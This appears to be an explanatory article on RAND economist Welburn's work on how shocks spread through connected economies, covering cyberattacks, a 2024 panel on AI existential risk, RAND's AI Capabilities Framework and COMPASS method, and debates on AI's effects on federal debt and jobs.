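*Propagation of negative shocks across nation-wide firm networks* simulates an extreme case with no recovery. The researchers destroyed 7,332 randomly chosen firms, one at a time, and let the losses spread for a year. About 87% of the firms caused almost no damage, but 9.7% each cost the economy more than a tenth of its annual output. The real share is probably lower because customers find other suppliers and damaged firms reopen.

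In a 2022 primer on systemic cyber risk, Forscey, Bateman and colleagues wrote that real cyber outages had mostly been short and manageable, and that the available models were too crude for confident conclusions. Slow recovery can be very expensive, though. A ransomware attack on Costa Rica in 2022 lasted nearly two months and cost an estimated 2.4% of annual GDP, according to *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*.

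The Costa Rican attack hit more than 20 government agencies, and the NotPetya malware caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017. NotPetya cost the drug company Merck $870 million, FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million, according to *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk*. Both attacks look more like common-cause failures, which hit many organisations directly, than cascades, in which one organisation's failure brings down others. They therefore fall largely outside what Welburn and Strong's 2021 model measures.

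## How he came to AI, and what he says about it

Welburn treats AI as another shock to a connected economy, after debt crises and cyberattacks. He seems to have first commented publicly on AI in early 2024, and most of his published work on it came out in 2025. In that time his main subject shifted from who would own the gains from AI to how fast businesses would adopt it. Adoption means actual use by firms and public bodies, which can lag far behind what AI systems can do.

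### The 2024 panel on existential risk

In early 2024, Welburn joined four RAND colleagues on a panel about whether AI could cause a catastrophe or even end humanity. His worst case was an economic one, in which the owners of capital also own the newest technology, hold all the wealth and make all the decisions, according to RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024). When a machine takes over a paid task, the worker's pay can go to the machine's owner instead, which shifts income from people who live on wages to people who own shares.

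Welburn pointed out that wealth and power were already concentrated in 2023, before AI had much effect. He also worried that AI could build racial and gender bias into decisions that affect people's chances in life, according to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity’s Greatest Challenge Yet*.

He still expected humanity to get through what he called the "technological shock" of AI. He and Nidhi Kalra thought AI was not an irreversible threat at the time, because people had overcome serious challenges before. Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott disagreed, and Edward Geist was unsure. Alstott's main fear was an engineered pandemic, because a lack of knowledge had kept most people from making biological weapons and AI could supply that knowledge.

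The argument from history works better for Welburn's risk than for Alstott's, because voters can tax capital more heavily after a bad decade for wages, while deaths from a pandemic are irreversible.

### The Treasury comment and the history workshop

On 12 June 2024, the U.S. Treasury asked for views on the uses and risks of AI in financial services. It received 103 letters, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*. RAND sent a comment with observations and proposed remedies. The comment's listing names no author, so it is unclear whether Welburn helped write it.

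On the same day, RAND and the Long Run Institute, a group that applies history to current decisions, held a workshop on AI governance in Washington. Welburn wrote it up with Robert Lempert of RAND, and Laurence Mussio and Michael Aldous from the institute's side. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop as a test of backcasting, in which people imagine a good future and then work out how the world could have got there.

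The twelve participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. In the morning, they pretended they had written a 2045 bestseller about how AI had helped humanity flourish. Over lunch they heard three case studies, on machines that displaced workers, on technology booms and crashes, and on the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. They then revised their stories.

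In the morning, the groups mostly criticized the futures RAND had given them. After lunch, they talked more broadly about how institutions might change. Lempert and colleagues thought that history had helped, but a second session might well be broader anyway, because people have already made their obvious objections. The researchers had no comparison group and recommended that future workshops give the case studies to only some participants.

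Workshop participants worried that dependence on a few cloud computing and data storage providers could create systemic risk, as Welburn and Strong had said about Amazon. The case study on displaced workers also covered the Engels pause, a period in the early nineteenth century when Britain's economy grew but real wages hardly did. That history is a useful caution about Welburn's optimism on the panel, because a society can get through a technological shock even if a generation of its workers gains little.

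### The Rethink volume and its scale of AI abilities

RAND's Social and Economic Policy Rethink is a series about problems that span several policy areas. Welburn led the first volume, seven reports from autumn 2025. According to RAND's *Rethinking Social and Economic Policy Systems*, the reports cover how the pace of AI adoption will affect different economic sectors and the country's well-being. Donors and RAND's own income, rather than a federal sponsor, paid for at least part of this work, so the volume may be a better guide to what Welburn and his colleagues think is important.

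One of its two main tools is the AI Capabilities Framework, a scale of AI ability levels for comparing economic sectors. *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation* (Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues, 2025), which Welburn wrote with seven others, introduced the framework. Systems at the higher levels can work on their own for long periods. A bank might use a low-level system to flag suspicious payments for a clerk to check, while a higher-level system might investigate the payment, freeze the account and deal with the customer without help.

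The report placed four sectors as follows:

| Sector | Position in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Health care | Mainly at lower levels |
| Financial services | Mostly at lower levels, with some signs of higher abilities in trading, risk management and customer service |
| Climate and energy | At lower levels, with early attempts at sustained autonomous operation |
| Transportation | At lower levels, with some progress towards sustained autonomous operation |

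The scale is meant to match policies to a system's abilities. If a system only advises a doctor, a hospital mainly needs to check its accuracy. If the system acts alone, the hospital also needs a way to stop it and a rule about who is liable.

The placements are now more than a year old, and AI agents have improved a lot since then. The scale also partly measures adoption, because the placements describe the systems that organisations had deployed. A sector could rank low because its firms were cautious, even if better systems were on sale.

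### COMPASS and a trading example

The second tool, COMPASS, is a five-step method for tracing how a disruption spreads and choosing policy responses. The name stands for Comprehensive Mapping Protocol for Anticipating and Adapting to Systemic Shocks. RAND's *COMPASS* (2025) proposes using it for pandemics and natural disasters as well as AI.

AI trading is a good illustration, though this example is not RAND's. Suppose ten funds hold the same share, and each fund's AI system sells once the price has fallen by 5%. Each sale lowers the price by another 2 percentage points. A 5% fall then sets off all ten sales, and the total fall grows to 25%. But if the funds sell at different points, the first at 5%, the next at 10% and so on, the same fall sets off only one sale, and the selling stops with the price down 7%. The danger comes from the systems being similar, even if each fund's rule is sensible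 by itself.

An analyst could take this case through the five steps:

1. Identify the disruptor. Here it is the spread of trading systems that learn from similar data and settle on similar strategies.
2. Trace the primary and secondary impacts. The price falls first. Lenders who accepted the shares as security then ask borrowers for more cash, and the borrowers sell other assets to raise it.
3. List the people and organisations affected, such as the funds, their lenders, the exchange and pension savers who have never heard of the share.
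4. Decide which outcomes matter and what policy should aim for. A regulator might want to prevent crashes without losing the cheaper trading that AI makes possible.
5. Compare responses. An exchange could pause trading after a sharp fall, or a regulator could run many firms' systems through the same simulated crash to see whether they all sell.

The second step is the most characteristic of Welburn because it applies contagion from his debt models. The example also combines two of the types of failure that he and Strong had distinguished earlier. The shared strategy is a common cause, and the falling price then produces a cascade.

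COMPASS is more of a checklist than a model. It would help an official remember the pension savers, but not estimate how likely a crash is or judge whether a pause would work. Some traders might even sell faster to get out before the pause.

In early 2026, systems that trade with a high degree of autonomy and no human supervision were "not yet a reality in financial markets", according to *AI in Trading* (2026), a report from the industry standards body FMSB. But herding doesn't require full autonomy. In August 2007, several hedge funds with similar computer-driven strategies lost heavily within days, as one fund's sales pushed down the prices of shares that others held. In *AI in Capital Markets*, the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, lists harm from self-learning trading algorithms among its risks and asks whether it should have more powers if interactions between models disrupt markets.

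### Growth and federal debt

The volume also covers AI's effects on the whole economy. RAND's overview of the volume, *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands* (2025), reports potential gains for productivity growth and the federal debt but "limited visibility" into the effects on jobs. It gives no figure for either gain.

Growth matters for debt because economists usually measure a government's debt as a share of GDP. Suppose the debt equals GDP today and grows by 5% a year. If GDP grows by 4% a year, the debt reaches about 133% of GDP after 30 years. If AI raises GDP growth to 5%, the debt stays at 100%, even if the government doesn't raise tax rates or cut spending.

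Later estimates by other economists give qualified support to RAND's hopeful view of the debt. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Yale Budget Lab found moderate AI adoption could bring labour productivity growth of 2.5% a year, enough to slow and eventually reverse the rise in debt relative to GDP. But AI would reverse the rise completely only if the government gave up supporting the workers AI displaces.

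Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner's *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) compares several long-term scenarios. In the mildest, AI raises everyone's income by the same proportion, according to World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*. In the most severe, displaced workers never find new jobs and income shifts heavily to the owners of capital. Columbia Gorge News reported that even then, debt would reach about 126% of GDP, 49 percentage points below the official baseline.

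Elmendorf warned against taking comfort from this result because it assumes that the government does nothing about the disruption, which he neither expects nor recommends. A smaller debt could therefore mean that the government had left displaced workers without help.

Two of Welburn's RAND colleagues have since studied something close to the worst case he described on the panel. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) includes two scenarios in which displaced workers do not find new jobs. Price and Suresh suggest that a universal income could keep people spending, if the government had a reliable way to pay for it. They would also consider regulation, special taxes or nationalisation if a few AI companies made windfall profits.

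### The Barron's article

Welburn made his fullest public argument about jobs in an October 2025 Barron's commentary, *AI Is Making Jobs, Not Taking Them*, written with the RAND economist Vegard Nygaard. They argue that the near future of the economy depends more on how fast businesses adopt AI than on how fast AI improves.

They used Census Bureau surveys to show that adoption was slow and uneven. Just over 2% of businesses in transportation and warehousing used AI, compared with roughly 10% in finance and insurance. Even in the information sector, only 25% used generative AI to produce goods and services. They also cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology paper that found 95% of firms were getting no return on their AI investments. They thought the more telling finding was that few companies had built AI into their core business.

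Sytsma (2025) writes in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* that AI's effects on productivity may take time to appear, as those of electricity and the internet did. Such delays are normal for a major technology. Many factories at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

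Welburn and Nygaard also object to treating exposed tasks as lost jobs. OpenAI estimated that 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks exposed to language models, and 19% could have at least half exposed. In OpenAI's study, a task is exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half, so a person may still do the task.

Suppose ten accountants spend half their time on such tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take. The firm could do the same work with seven or eight accountants, or keep all ten and do a third more work. If cheaper accounting attracts enough new clients, the firm may even hire more. Exposure figures alone can't show which will happen, because they don't measure demand.

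Welburn and Nygaard again used Census data to examine AI's effect on actual jobs. Some businesses had cut staff after using AI to replace workers' tasks, but a larger share reported that AI had increased their employment.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds because it counts firms, not workers. If ten firms each hire one person and one firm cuts a hundred, ten times as many firms report gains as losses, but there are 90 fewer jobs. Firms that were already growing may also be more likely to buy new technology.

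The comparison also leaves out firms that don't use AI. A design agency may lay off staff because its clients have moved to a rival that does use AI, but its survey answers would not link those job losses to AI. Welburn's network models are meant to trace this kind of effect on other firms, so it is surprising that the article doesn't mention it.

The article is more cautious than its headline. According to the article, AI had increased employment "at least so far", and a substantial share of businesses planned to replace human tasks with AI soon. It describes slow adoption as giving workers and policymakers time to prepare.

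### Adoption a year later

That time has been shorter than readers might have expected from the 2025 figures. By December 2026, a quarter of all US businesses used AI, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census figures in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math". The share of all firms was 5.4% in spring 2024 and 3.7% a year earlier, according to Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market*.

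A change in the survey probably explains some of the rise. The 25% in the Barron's article covers only the use of generative AI to produce goods and services, so it leaves out a firm that uses a chatbot only for payroll. The Census Bureau appears to have widened its question in late 2025 to include any business function. The industry groups may also differ, since "computing and publishing" is not necessarily the whole information sector. Adoption there almost certainly rose, but these figures don't show that it more than doubled in a year.

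Business surveys can also miss employees' own use of AI, because the manager who fills in the survey may not know that an employee uses a chatbot every day. Equitable Growth cites research by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who found that generative AI had spread through workplaces faster than the personal computer.

The claim that adoption matters more than capability is harder to test, because the time AI saves depends on the two multiplied together. Suppose AI can save a quarter of the time on a fifth of all tasks, and a quarter of businesses use it. If those businesses are typical, the whole economy saves 1.25% of its working time. Doubling either the number of businesses that use AI or the share of tasks it can help with would double the saving.

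Adoption also has a limit. When 2% of transportation firms use AI, the number of users can grow fiftyfold, but once 60% of an industry uses it, that number can't double, so further gains must come from deeper use or better AI. Better AI may also speed up adoption, since a system that can learn a company's software on its own is easier to install. Welburn and Nygaard's claim was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, although many firms that count as users may still use AI very little.

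### The jobs debate

Economists' forecasts of AI's effects differ mainly over how many tasks AI can do, how quickly firms adopt it and how much they invest in the changes that make it useful, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026). It found no consensus on whether the economy is just in a slow period of adjustment before larger gains.

One camp, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "the alarmed", expects demand for labour to collapse across large parts of the economy within a few years. They think AI will substitute for human intellect in many fields at once, leaving displaced office workers few similar jobs to move to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

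A commentator for the Progressive Policy Institute quotes Amodei's forecast and calls such an outcome highly unlikely. The commentator notes that earlier predictions of job collapses were premature, including the "retail apocalypse" that online shopping was supposed to cause, and that forecasters tend to overlook the jobs an innovation creates. Welburn and Nygaard make a similar point, that the result depends on new tasks as well as replaced ones. But online shopping changed one industry, whose workers could look for jobs in others, while people alarmed about AI expect it to affect many industries at once.

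The early data support the optimists. Jobs and wages grew faster between 2023 and 2025 in the occupations most exposed to AI than in those with little exposure, according to research by the investment company Vanguard cited in the Washington Examiner's *The AI 'job apocalypse' that never came*. The figures are good evidence against the claim that AI had caused mass unemployment by 2025. However, they are a poor basis for predicting employment in 2027, because most businesses were not yet using AI during the period studied and the systems were much less capable than they are now.

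Employment figures also would not show whether Welburn's worry from 2024 is coming true, because everyone could keep a job while a growing share of income went to the owners of AI. Economists would need to track wages and profits as well, and the Barron's article covers only jobs.

The Carnegie Endowment recommends policies that would be useful whichever side is right. Governments could collect better data, test training programmes and try wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job. Wage insurance would cost little if Welburn and Nygaard are right about displacement, and it would already be in place if they are wrong.
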